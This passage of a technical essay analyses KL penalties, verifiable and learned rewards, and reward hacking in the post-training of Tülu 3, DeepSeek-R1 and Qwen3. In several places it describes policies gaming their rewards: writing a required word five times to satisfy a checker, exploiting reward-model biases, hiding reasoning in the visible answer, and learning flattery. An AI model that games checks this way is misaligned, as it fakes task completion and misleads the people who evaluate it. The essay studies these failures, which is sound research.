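| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

### PPO with a reward of 10

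The last stage uses about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half are problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and the rest are requests with a constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct response gets a reward of 10 and an incorrect one gets 0. A response that has no end marker gets −10, which discourages the model from running on until it hits the length limit.

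Training starts from the DPO model, which also becomes the new reference, so the penalty protects what the preference stage taught.

Tülu 3 defines RLVR as the RLHF objective with a verifier in place of the reward model, and keeps the KL penalty. The team swept the penalty's coefficient, β, separately for PPO against a reward model and PPO against verifiers. For the final verifiable stage, they used 0.05 for the 8B model and 0.07 for the 70B model. The paper prints 0.7 for the 70B model, almost certainly a misprint, since the training command and Ai2's model card for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B both have 0.07.

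With a reward of 10, a β of 0.05 is a weak penalty, equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1. At the optimum, the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one is multiplied by $e^{200}$. For a prompt that the DPO model answers correctly 42% of the time, its average on MATH, keeping only the correct responses would produce a KL divergence of 0.87 and a penalty of about 0.04, while average reward would rise by 5.8. The penalty therefore does not prevent the model from learning the task, and it matters more for drift that brings no reward. A further divergence of 20 from such drift would add a penalty of 1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

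The 8B model changed little on tasks outside the training set. Between the DPO model and the final one, its score fell from 68.7 to 68.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stayed at 83.9 on HumanEval, a coding test. The penalty is meant to limit such changes, but the stage was also short. Ai2 lists 100,000 responses in batches of 224, or about 450 batches, at a low learning rate. Without a matching run at β = 0, we can't tell how much of the stability came from the penalty and how much from the short run.

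### Adding reward-model scores to the verifier

The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, training with β values from 0.1 down to 0.001. The verifiable reward alone did better, and they advise against using the scores.

Adding learned scores to the verifiable reward can do worse than using the verifiable reward alone, even though the verifier's 10 points are much larger than most differences between learned scores. With the verifiable reward alone, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the reference's proportions. Learned scores favor some correct answers over others. If the scores are added at full weight and one correct solution scores a point above another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and $e^{1000}$ at β = 0.001. The policy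 would end up writing the correct solutions with the highest learned scores, whether or not those scores have anything to do with good mathematics.

A much larger coefficient might have limited this effect. At β = 1, the one-point preference would multiply the ratio by only 2.7, while a correct answer would still gain a factor of 22,000 over a wrong one. Multiplying the learned scores by 0.1 and keeping β = 0.1 would also reduce the preference's factor to 2.7. The sweep covered a hundredfold range, but by this calculation even a small learned preference would dominate the choice among correct answers throughout it. A short run may stop long before reaching the optimum that the calculation assumes, so the calculation suggests why the mixture could fail but doesn't establish that it failed for this reason.

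The experiment also covers only one task, school maths word problems, where the learned score had little to add because a program already checks the single numerical answer. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of general chat responses rated by GPT-4, so it was not specialised for judging mathematical solutions. A better reward model, or one that scored only requests for advice while the verifier handled the maths, might have given a different result. The sweep stopped at 0.001, so it did not test mixing the rewards without a penalty. The experiment is good evidence against adding a general chat score to a reliable maths check, but much weaker evidence about hybrid pipelines in general.

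### Lower β, more drift

The team also found that, even when every reward was verifiable, lowering the penalty coefficient β moved the trained models further from their starting point, and their average benchmark scores usually fell. They called this overoptimization but noted an exception among the runs they plotted, so a larger divergence does not by itself mean a worse model.

The term has a broader meaning here than in Gao and colleagues' work, because the Tülu 3 average includes knowledge, coding, chat and safety tests that the verifiers never score. On maths prompts, where the check is close to exact, a falling average probably reflects damage to abilities outside the training set more than wrong answers that the checker accepts. A KL penalty is a reasonable defence against this damage.

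On the instruction-following prompts, the model can exploit the check itself. The team published examples in which the model satisfied the constraint at the expense of the request. In an invented example, a prompt asks for a short history of tea that contains the word "cup" at least five times. The program only counts the word, so a response that consists of "cup" written five times earns the full 10 points, the same as a thoughtful page on the subject. The shorter response also gives the model fewer chances to break the constraint.

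The penalty discourages that response because the DPO model would almost never write it. Suppose its probability under the reference is $e^{-30}$. A policy that always wrote it would have a divergence of 30, so at β = 0.05 it would lose 1.5 of its 10 points and score 8.5. A policy that satisfied the constraint 95% of the time with proper answers and little drift would score higher, at about 9.5, but one that managed only 70% would score lower than the exploit. The same small coefficient can therefore be strong enough for a constraint the model already handles well but too weak for a harder one. At β = 0.01 the penalty would be only 0.3, and the exploit would score higher in both cases.

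Ai2 has since replaced the instruction-following verifiers and their data, and reports better results with the new ones. Anyone who wants to reproduce the original models has to select the old verifier class in the code.

The sweep does not show that a penalty works better than a shorter run. At a given number of steps, a model trained with a low β has moved further from the starting model than one trained with a high β, and an earlier checkpoint from the low-β run might have matched the high-β model. Ai2 could have used earlier checkpoints, since its commands save one every 100 steps for the 8B model and every 40 for the 70B.

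### The reward model inside PPO

The final PPO stage did use a reward model, to initialize the value network, which predicts future reward. Ai2 trained this 8B reward model for one pass on the same preference data it used for the 8B model's DPO stage. A reward model is a convenient starting point because it already takes a prompt and response and outputs a number. Ai2 used the same 8B model to initialize the value network in the 70B and 405B runs, so the value network in those runs was much smaller than the policy.

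The PPO commands load this reward model but multiply its scores by zero, so they add nothing to the reward. The value network's prediction only sets the baseline against which PPO compares the outcome. If it predicts 7, the advantage is 3 for a correct answer and −7 for a wrong one. If it predicts 2, the advantages are 8 and −2. The correct answer comes out 10 points ahead in both cases.

That subtraction holds exactly only if PPO compares each prediction with the final outcome. Tülu 3 uses a common compromise that also compares successive predictions with each other, which reduces noise but lets errors in the value network affect the updates. With its setting of λ = 0.95, the final reward's direct weight is 0.95 raised to the power of a token's distance from the end, which is 36% at 20 tokens and 0.6% at 100. For earlier tokens, nearly all the information comes from changes in the value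 network's predictions. A value network that initially scored appealing answers as if they were correct could therefore misdirect some early updates.

Training corrects this error because the verifier returns 0 when the model writes an appealing wrong answer, and the value network learns to predict less reward for such answers. If the reward included the reward model's score, the same answer would earn a bonus every time, and the value network would learn to predict that bonus. The initial weights may affect how quickly the policy learns, but they do not create a lasting incentive to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

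### Tülu 3 405B and Tülu 3.1

In *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes to surpass the performance of DeepSeek* (2025), Ai2 announced that it had extended the recipe to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The last stage again used PPO with a KL penalty, but trained only on MATH prompts. Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*, and the training command both give a β of 0.05, but they differ on the maximum response length and the number of training episodes.

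The preference stage had lowered this model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and the verifiable stage raised it to 67.3. Its scores also rose slightly on GSM8K, instruction following and safety, none of which it trained on in that stage, while HumanEval fell from 97.2 to 95.9. The 7.4-point gain on MATH suggests that a penalty of this size does not stop a model from learning mathematics. But the responses were at most 2,048 tokens long, so these runs do not test *DAPO*'s argument, which concerns models that learn to reason at much greater length.

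Tülu 3.1, a revised 8B model, made larger changes to the last stage. According to its model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO and lowered β to 0.01. GRPO has no value network, so this stage no longer uses a reward model. Ai2's later Olmo 3 has no KL penalty.

The drop from 0.05 to 0.01 looks like a fivefold loosening, but most of it comes from the change of algorithm. The gap between right and wrong is 10 points in the PPO runs and at least 2 after GRPO's standardization. The last column below divides β by that gap:

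| Model | Algorithm | Prompts | β | Penalty for one unit of divergence, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PPO | Maths and instructions | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | PPO | Maths and instructions | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Tülu 3 405B | PPO | MATH only | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | GRPO | Maths and instructions | 0.01 | At most 0.5% |

The two 8B models thus have equally strong penalties on prompts where half the responses are correct. The penalty in Tülu 3.1 is weaker on easier and harder prompts. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, the standardized gap between correct and incorrect rewards is about 4.1, and the penalty coefficient falls to 0.24% of that gap.

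Tülu 3.1 improved on the original 8B model in 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and the average rose from 64.8 to 66.3. MATH went from 43.7 to 47.8 and GSM8K from 87.6 to 90.0. Ai2 describes the improvements as "across the board", but the safety average fell from 85.5 to 81.2. No verifier in this stage scores safety, so only the penalty protects it. The weaker penalty is one of several possible causes of the decline. The learning rate was also higher and stayed constant instead of decaying as the original's had, and the run sampled 16 responses per prompt. Based on the figures on the two model cards, the final checkpoint had trained on about 15 times as many responses as the original.

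Ai2 also relied on early stopping. The team planned a run of 10 million responses, tracked benchmark scores during training, and chose the checkpoint from step 1,920, after about 1.5 million responses.

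## DeepSeek-R1: a small penalty and a short phase of preference rewards

Tülu 3's final recipe left learned scores out of the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, included them in the reward for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. The last stage of R1's training combined programmatic checks with preference reward models. The KL coefficient was very small and probably did not change when the reward models were added. DeepSeek limited reward hacking mainly by keeping the preference phase short.

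DeepSeek had already combined rule-based and learned rewards in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. It used rules to check maths answers and test cases to check code. A reward model compared free-form answers with known ones, and also scored responses to requests with no correct answer, such as creative writing. To make this model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score. V3's training objective contained a KL penalty, but DeepSeek did not report the value of β.

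### R1-Zero and the stages of R1

Before R1, DeepSeek built R1-Zero, which learned from verifiable rewards alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was an accuracy score plus a format score for putting reasoning inside designated tags. The team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take a lot of computation. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

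Other developers dropped the KL penalty under similar conditions. DeepSeek kept it, with β = 0.001.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning to produce a checkpoint called Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with verifiable rewards only, turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek then sampled responses from Dev2, kept the correct ones, and assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation. Fine-tuning on this collection produced Dev3, and a final reinforcement learning stage turned Dev3 into R1.

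The fine-tuning that produced Dev3 started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the reasoning stage affected Dev3 only through the sampled responses, not through its weight changes. The final stage presumably used Dev3 as its initial reference, so its KL penalty would not have measured divergence from Dev1 or Dev2.

### Which prompts get which reward

Guo and colleagues write the reward for the final stage as a sum:

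$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}},$$

where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ is the accuracy score plus the format score, and $R_{\text{general}}$ is a reward model's score plus the format score. The formula seems to add a checker's score to a reward model's score on every response, but it describes a whole batch. Any one prompt gets either the reasoning reward or the general reward.

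Rules score responses to the reasoning prompts: 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Reward models score responses to the general prompts, which comprise 66,000 questions in areas such as creative writing, editing and role-play, and 12,000 for testing harmlessness. Each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scores its responses, so the recipe needs no weight to balance helpfulness against safety on a single response.

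The language term applies to every prompt. It is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so a program can compute it. When all the sampled answers to a maths problem are correct and properly formatted, GRPO's standardization means that a difference between 97% and 99% of words in the target language determines which answers training reinforces.

### The helpfulness and safety models

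To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of responses. Using the prompt format of the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, because language-model judges can favour a response for its position. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

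This left 66,000 pairs. A language model supplied the preferences in these pairs, although Guo and colleagues describe the aim as capturing human preferences. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus a layer that outputs a score.

For the safety model, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It trained the model to classify individual responses instead of comparing pairs. The safety model scores the policy's entire output, including the reasoning, which can contain harmful material even when the final summary is harmless. The helpfulness model scores only the summary.

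DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens and used the same settings for the safety model, but set no length limit for scoring. R1's responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, so the safety model may have scored responses several times longer than any in its training data.

To minimize interference with the reasoning, DeepSeek hid it from the helpfulness reward model, so that model can't reward reasoning for its style. But GRPO gives the whole response a single advantage, so when a summary scores well, training also reinforces the reasoning before it. On a helpfulness prompt, only the format and language terms score the reasoning directly, and neither depends on whether it is sound. The reasoning can therefore become less sound without lowering the reward, as long as the summary still scores well.

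### The KL settings

Guo and colleagues report these settings, with gaps for the final stage:

| | R1-Zero | R1, reasoning stage | R1, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Verifiable | Verifiable | Verifiable, plus reward models in the last 400 steps |
| β | 0.001 | 0.001 | Not stated, probably 0.001 |
| Reference replaced by latest policy | Every 400 steps | Every 400 steps | Not stated, probably the same |
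| Clip ratio | Not stated | 10 | Not stated, probably 10 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Steps | 10,400 | Not stated | 1,700 |

The entries marked "probably" are based on one sentence, where DeepSeek writes that the final stage "retains most of the parameters" of the reasoning stage and that the key difference is a lower temperature. A change in β would also have been worth mentioning, so 0.001 is a reasonable inference, but DeepSeek does not confirm it.

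If the inference is right, DeepSeek kept the penalty throughout and did not strengthen it when it added the reward models, so R1 is not an example of a developer restoring the penalty for learned rewards. The penalty was also weak by the standards of Tülu 3. On a maths prompt where half the responses are correct, it was a tenth as strong as Tülu 3.1's.

Clipping added little further restraint. A clip ratio of 10 allows probability ratios from −9 to 11, instead of the usual 0.8 to 1.2. A probability ratio cannot be negative, so clipping never limits how far training can lower the probability of a bad response. For a good response, clipping takes effect only when the probability reaches eleven times its value under the sampling policy. DeepSeek found that a lower clip ratio removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

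This looseness matters because DeepSeek made many updates on each set of samples. The model generated 8,192 responses at a time, and the trainer split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one update per batch, so 400 steps cover 25 rounds of sampling.

The KL penalty took up less memory in DeepSeek's training than people usually assume when they argue for removing it. DeepSeek's software loads the reference model together with the reward model, runs the responses through both, and then moves them out of GPU memory to make room for the next phase. The forward pass through the reference model still takes time.

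### What a moving reference does to drift

Each replacement of the reference returns the measured divergence to zero, so everything the policy has learned so far becomes free.

The exact solution to the standard objective shows how much this can matter. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each replacement. After one interval, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. That policy becomes the new reference, so the next optimum multiplies it by the same factor again. After $n$ intervals,

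$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{n\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/n. If response B starts at 10% and its reward is 1 point higher than A's, then at β = 1 its probability rises to 23% after one interval, 45% after two, 69% after three and 86% after four. The final policy diverges from the original by 1.58, but the divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.12.

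R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 intervals of 400, which would reduce the effective coefficient from 0.001 to about 0.00004. This calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because real runs stop well short of the optima it assumes and GRPO has different optima. The penalty can still discourage sudden changes within an interval, but it sets no fixed limit on the total change over the run.

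*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer account of the work, explains that training a model to reason at length may take thousands of steps, during which the policy can move far from the initial reference. DeepSeek updated the reference to balance room for exploration against stability. *DAPO* makes the same observation about long reasoning and removes the KL penalty altogether.

DeepSeek also saw an advantage in where GRPO places the penalty, because PPO's per-token penalty accumulates over a response and may discourage long reasoning. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token, it sums to 50 over a 1,000-token response and 500 over a 10,000-token one. At β = 0.001, the shorter response would lose 0.05 points of reward and the longer one 0.5.

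In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA later used a moving reference to train a small model derived from R1 with verifiable rewards and a β of 0.0001. It found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss, which shrank the useful updates. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in related work, where training against a fixed reference stalled after a few hundred steps. NVIDIA replaced the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule, and progress resumed. But it also reset the optimizer each time and sometimes changed the data or other settings, so the new reference may not fully explain the recovery.

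The estimator that both NVIDIA and DeepSeek used may explain how a term with a coefficient of 0.0001 could dominate other terms. It contains the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. If a sampled token is 22,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference, the estimate is about 22,000, and the penalty at β = 0.0001 is about 2.2, as large as a substantial advantage. Such tokens are rare, but a few can have a large effect. DeepSeek corrected the estimator in its later model V3.2.

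A moving reference is riskier with a learned reward. Suppose an exploit starts at one in a thousand responses and grows to 5% before the reference is replaced. A policy that uses the exploit half the time has a divergence of 2.76 from the original reference but only 0.83 from the new one. The penalty also begins to resist any decline below 5%, because the new reference uses the exploit at that rate.

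*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, warns against refreshing the reference for this reason. It describes runs in which reward and divergence keep rising while scores on a separate test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, the guide recommends a fixed reference with a larger β or an earlier stop, and a β of at least 0.001. R1's coefficient just meets that minimum, but its reference was refreshed during training.

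### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

In the final stage, DeepSeek trained the model only on reasoning prompts for the first 1,300 steps. It added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning at scale remains an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build. For these tasks, they relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

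At 32 prompts per step, the 400-step phase covers only 12,800 prompts. Some of these were reasoning prompts, so the model saw less than a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts available. The experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that a short phase is a reasonable substitute for a strong penalty, provided the developer knows when to stop.

The lower temperature may also have helped. DeepSeek reduced it from 1 to 0.7 for the whole final stage because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales. At 0.7, a token with a probability of one in a thousand and a single alternative drops to about one in 19,000. In a round of 8,192 responses, an exploit that depends on such a token would appear about eight times at temperature 1, but less than once in two rounds at 0.7. Training cannot reinforce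 an exploit that never appears in the samples. However, the lower temperature also makes rare good responses rarer, and it would not reduce exploits made of common tokens.

The preference phase and the interval between reference replacements are both 400 steps long, and DeepSeek does not say whether this is a coincidence. If it counted the intervals from the start of the final stage, it replaced the reference at steps 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600. In that case, the preference phase began with the policy from step 1,200 as its reference, which no reward model had influenced. For the last 100 steps, the reference was a policy with 300 steps of preference training, so the penalty would have helped to preserve any exploit that policy had learned.

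If DeepSeek instead replaced the reference when it introduced the reward models, the reference stayed fixed for the whole phase and had not been trained on preference rewards. The penalty would then have worked as it does in ordinary RLHF, though very weakly. The replacements may also have been among the settings that DeepSeek did not retain.

### The reward-hacking figure

A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* plots about 700 steps of a run with the helpfulness model. The reward rises (on a scale from 3 to 5) while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the policy solves on one attempt falls (on a scale from 0.28 to 0.36). DeepSeek wanted to avoid this outcome, and says that a policy can learn to exploit systematic biases in the reward model, which can worsen performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

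The graph shows that, in a major developer's own training setup, a learned reward can rise while ability elsewhere falls. This is consistent with the concern that a reward model can damage behaviour on prompts it does not score. It also gives a practical reason for a 400-step limit, since the run in the graph lasted much longer.

It is weaker evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense. The graph has no independent measure of helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether responses to general prompts got better, got worse or just changed. Coding ability could also have declined because the model forgot skills that the run did not exercise. DeepSeek does not say whether the run included coding prompts with verifiable rewards, which would have helped prevent forgetting.

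A programmatic reward can have a similar side effect. In another experiment, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 with and without the language-consistency reward. With the reward, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but its coding score dropped slightly. A small drop in coding performance therefore does not by itself show that the policy has exploited a learned reward model.

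The graph is even weaker evidence about the KL penalty, because DeepSeek gives neither the coefficient nor the model for that run. If β was 0.001, as elsewhere, a penalty of that size did not prevent the decline. If β was zero, the graph shows only that the decline can happen without a penalty. DeepSeek published no comparison between values of β, so a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.1 might have prevented the decline, delayed it, or slowed the decline and the gain in reward equally. DeepSeek preferred to shorten the phase, but that does not show that a stronger penalty had failed.

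### What the final stage gained and lost

The effect of the final stage appears in the difference between Dev3 and R1. Guo and colleagues report scores for every checkpoint, of which these are a selection:

| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | Change from Dev3 to R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard (chat quality) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
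| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 | +283 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | +1.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | +8.5 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| C-SimpleQA (facts, in Chinese) | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |
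| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |

The last column covers all 1,700 steps, fewer than a quarter of which used reward models. The reasoning stage, between Dev1 and Dev2, roughly shows the effect of verifiable rewards alone. It raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. The much larger gains in the final stage therefore probably came from the 400 steps with preference rewards.

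Those gains may overstate the improvement in quality. The helpfulness model learned from judgements in Arena-Hard's format, and the benchmark uses a language model as its judge. DeepSeek gave both the helpfulness model and the benchmark's judge only the final summary. A policy trained to score well with one would probably score well with the other, including through biases they share. IFEval is a better test because a program checks the answers. The IFEval score rose by 5.2 points in the final stage, compared with 0.3 in the reasoning stage, so at least part of the improvement was real.

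Only three of the 20 benchmark scores that Guo and colleagues report fell, two of them by just 0.2 points. The third, larger drop was on C-SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge in Chinese. A safety reward could cause such a drop by teaching the model to decline more questions, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

The model's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, the opposite of the trend in the reward-hacking graph. A short preference phase, in a stage that also used verifiable rewards on coding problems, evidently did not cancel the model's progress in programming, though it may have reduced it. DeepSeek gives no scores for step 1,300, just before it added the reward models, so a larger gain in the first 1,300 steps could hide a decline over the last 400.

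## Qwen3: three kinds of reward and no reported KL setting

Qwen3 is a family of open-weight language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Its training resembles DeepSeek-R1's, with verifiable rewards first and a mixture of verifiable and learned rewards later. Unlike DeepSeek, the Qwen team published benchmark scores from just before and after it introduced the learned rewards, but it did not say whether it used a KL penalty.

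### The four stages

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for the flagship Qwen3 models, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters. The smaller models learned by imitating the larger ones, a method called distillation.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions to problems with known answers or test cases. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, generated the solutions, and the team removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork. The team kept this stage short to leave room for improvement in the second stage, Reasoning RL, which uses reinforcement learning with verifiers.

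The third stage fine-tunes the model again, to answer with or without visible reasoning depending on a flag in the prompt. The second-stage model generated the reasoning examples, so that the fine-tuning would not undo what it had learned. The Qwen team continued from the weights that Reasoning RL had produced, whereas DeepSeek went back to its base model at the equivalent point. The fourth stage, General RL, adds learned rewards.

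### Reasoning RL: few problems and controlled entropy

Reasoning RL used only 3,995 problems, each paired with a verifier. The team chose problems that were absent from the first stage, covered many subfields, and were as hard as possible while still learnable. It trained with GRPO, using large batches and many responses per problem. The largest model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps.

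R1-Zero's run took 10,400 steps, but this cannot be compared directly with Qwen3's step count because the Qwen team gives no batch size. Qwen3 had also learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning began. *DAPO* argues for dropping the KL penalty because learning long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point, so its argument may apply less strongly to Qwen3.

The team attributes the stability of the run to control of the policy's entropy, which it kept steady or slowly rising. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is highest when every option is equally likely and zero when one option is certain. For a choice among $V$ tokens,

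$$H(\pi) = \ln V - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}),$$

so keeping entropy up amounts to limiting the divergence from a uniform distribution. It does not limit the divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference gives response A 90% and response B 10%, and training reverses the two figures. The entropy is 0.33 before and after, but the KL divergence from the reference is 1.76. If the policy instead drops B altogether, a change that a KL penalty barely resists, the entropy falls to zero. Entropy control therefore protects variety, but it cannot keep a model close to its starting point.

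### General RL: what can fool each reward

General RL covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The tasks train the model to follow instructions and formats, answer open-ended questions in a way people like, use tools, and handle special cases such as answering from retrieved documents. The team used three kinds of reward.

Qwen3 uses rules to score tasks such as following instructions and formats. The Qwen3 team says that well-designed rules are precise enough to prevent reward hacking, but a rule checks only what its designer thought to measure. For example, if a prompt asks for structured data with a "summary" field, a rule may accept an empty summary. When the user switches reasoning off, a rule can check that the section reserved for reasoning is empty, but the model could pass by moving the same reasoning into the visible answer.

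For other prompts, an earlier Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges the response against a reference answer. It might accept a response that offers two different answers or argues confidently for a wrong one. On an open-ended task, it might mark down a good response for differing from the reference.

Such judges make many mistakes. *CompassVerifier* (2025), which introduces a specialised answer-checking model, reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged 62.2% of answers correctly on average, and only 51.1% in mathematics. The Qwen team's prompts and tasks may have made judging easier. These accuracy figures also don't separate wrong acceptances, which a policy can exploit, from wrong rejections, which mostly slow learning.

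An unreliable judge can be a better reward than a strict rule. In a training experiment from the same paper, a model trained with a rule-based checker scored 63.1 on MATH500, a set of competition problems. A model trained with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the checker scored 81.6, even though the instruction-tuned model of that size was right only 58.0% of the time in the judging tests. This supports the Qwen team's argument that a judge accepts correct answers that a rigid rule would reject.

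A preference reward model scores responses without a reference answer. The team trained it on human preference data, whereas DeepSeek used a language model's preferences for R1. It covers the widest range of prompts, and the team credits it with making the model more helpful and engaging. It is also the easiest of the three to exploit, since the policy can exaggerate whatever people tend to prefer, such as length or confidence. The policy is especially likely to learn flattery when engagement is one of the aims.

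The Qwen team does not say how many prompts used each reward, or how it combined rewards when more than one applied to a response. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much influence the preference reward model had.

### What the team discloses about KL

The Qwen3 report, including its appendices, mentions KL divergence only in the section on distillation. In the last phase of distillation, a smaller model writes responses and is trained to minimize the KL divergence between its token probabilities and a larger model's. This resembles a KL penalty with the larger model as the reference policy and no reward. Because the aim is to move the smaller model toward a better one, the objective doesn't limit how far the smaller model moves from its own starting point.

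The Qwen3 Technical Report gives no β for either reinforcement learning stage, describes no reference policy and does not state that the team left out the KL penalty. The team's use of GRPO doesn't show whether there was a penalty, because the original algorithm includes one but developers also use the name for versions with β = 0. The report does not name the algorithm used for General RL.

The Qwen3 Technical Report gives no KL coefficient β, but it also omits the learning rate, the clipping range and the number of responses per prompt, so the omission doesn't indicate whether the team used a penalty. Qwen3 therefore cannot serve as an example of a hybrid pipeline that works without a KL penalty, or of one that needs it.

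### Scores before and after General RL

The team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are its scores with reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | After Reasoning RL | After the second fine-tuning | After General RL | Change in General RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat quality) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +4.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +6.6 |
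| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +6.8 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +15.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | −0.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | −0.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.5 |

General RL improved most of the abilities it trained, but scores on difficult maths and programming problems fell slightly. The team conjectures that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to solve complex problems. The team accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

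The drop on the AIME during General RL may be noise. Each score is an average over 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, and chance variation between attempts could give it a standard error of up to about 0.9 points. The model lost more on the AIME, 1.9 points, in the preceding fine-tuning stage. Reward hacking cannot explain that larger loss, because the stage had no reinforcement learning reward to exploit.

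With reasoning switched off, General RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the LiveCodeBench score from 31.1 to 31.3, so whatever weakened the model's long reasoning did not cause a general loss of mathematical or programming ability.

The table cannot show whether the remaining decline came from reward hacking, forgetting or the mix of training data. If the policy learned to exploit the preference reward model, for example by settling too early on a confident answer, it could have done the same on hard problems. Detecting such exploitation would require an independent measure of quality on the prompts that the reward model scored. As with R1, Arena-Hard is a poor substitute because its judge may share the reward model's biases. The IFEval gain is more reliable, but a policy can get better at following instructions while exploiting a reward model.

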